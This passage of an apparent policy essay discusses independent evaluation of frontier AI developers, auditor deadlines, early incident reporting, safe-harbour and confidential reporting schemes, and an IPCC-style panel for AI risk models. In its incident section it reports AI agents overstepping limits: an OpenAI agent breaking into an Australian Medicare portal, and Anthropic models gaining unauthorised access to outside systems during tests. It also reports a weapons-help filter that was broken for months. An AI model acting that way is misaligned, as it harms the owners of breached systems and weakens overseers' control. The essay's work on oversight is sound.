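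Anthropic's agreement with Accenture, a consulting firm, raises similar concerns. Accenture will test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company, and each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. It admits pooled or government funding would be better than paying Accenture directly, but says neither exists yet.

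A strict ban on mixing roles would be hard to apply, however, because so few people can do this work. METR judges Anthropic's surveys and recommends improvements to them in the same reviews. SecureBio evaluates AI models for Anthropic and also belongs to the group that is building CBRN risk models for the AI Office. SaferAI has built risk models, graded companies and helped to propose the framework behind the grades. The same few people are therefore checking methods they helped to develop, though this doesn't show that their judgements are biased. A narrower, more practical rule would bar anyone from auditing a risk model they helped to build or a company that pays them for other work.

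The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026. Under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

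The auditors will therefore be in place a month before the first standards they could use. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report their findings. Huo's news article *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also reports questions about the state of the science and the field's independence. Standards for internal controls could also leave out risk modelling, so an auditor might confirm that a company has a safety team and follows its own procedures without checking whether its risk estimate is any good.

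### Getting incidents reported early

Reviewers need to learn of failures soon enough to update their risk models. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For up to three months, anyone outside OpenAI who was modelling loss of control or attacks on government systems lacked a relevant case, and the portal's owner could not investigate the breach.

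Companies may also miss incidents involving their own models. In July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, which the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed. Staff found it in August, after coming across further transcripts while preparing material for METR. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

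The August risk report also disclosed that the company took eleven months to notice a gap in one of the automated filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Any risk estimate that assumed the filter was working during that time was too low.

Jackson and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, which would reduce penalties for developers that report problems early. The US Environmental Protection Agency has such a policy for pollution. It waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it. The policy excludes repeat offenders and violations that cause serious harm.

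The requirement for regular checks would be especially important for AI. If the deadline ran from the day a company discovered an incident, and the company had no duty to look for one, its safest course would be not to search the transcripts. A similar rule for AI could require systematic searches and give outside evaluators access to the raw records. That access would probably have revealed Anthropic's January incident sooner, since the company found it while preparing records for an evaluator.

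The workshop paper also proposes a confidential reporting channel like the one in aviation. Since 1976, NASA has collected reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The aviation regulator began the programme but handed it to NASA so that people would trust it. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

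This channel would suit an engineer who notices that a safety filter has stopped working. But the engineer would probably fear the employer more than a regulator, so people who use the channel would need legal protection against dismissal. The channel would also need to keep company names from the public while sharing technical details that other developers could use. That may be difficult because there are so few frontier developers that a detailed description of a failure could easily identify the company.

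Confidential reports would have done little to help Australia. A report without names can help the industry learn, but the owner of a breached system needs to know who broke in and what they accessed. Governments would need to separately require companies to notify victims quickly, even if they had reported the incident confidentially.

### A panel to combine the models

Somebody would also have to compare the models and explain to governments why their results differ. Jackson and colleagues use the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments created in 1988 to assess climate research, as an example.

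The IPCC assesses climate model results from a separate project in which modelling groups around the world run the same experiments with the same inputs. AI risk modelling has no equivalent project. A panel on AI risk would have little to compare until several teams estimate the same scenario from the same evidence, so shared experiments should probably come first.

The panel also defines the words it uses for likelihood. "Unlikely" means a chance of at most 33 per cent, and "very unlikely" means at most 10 per cent. AI developers could adopt such a scale straight away, but it would need much lower bands for catastrophes, where the difference between 1 and 0.01 per cent matters a great deal.

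Political pressure has been a persistent problem for the IPCC. Governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line. In 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, one of the lead authors, complained that they had cut almost three-quarters of the summary's text on international cooperation. The full report kept the material, but few politicians read the full report. Governments might put even more pressure on assessments of AI, since a finding that one country's leading developer posed an unacceptable risk would affect that country's economy and military plans.

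The closest existing body produces the *International AI Safety Report*. According to IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, the British government commissioned the 2026 edition, a British government institute hosts the secretariat, and an advisory panel has members from the countries that attended the 2023 AI safety summit. This arrangement depends heavily on one government's support. The report is produced much faster than the IPCC's full assessments, which take five to seven years each, but even a yearly report would be too slow for risk models whose assumptions can fail within four months.

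A panel on AI risk could keep its models and assumptions in a public register, and let governments approve only an occasional summary. Governments could still weaken the summary, but anyone could compare it with the register.
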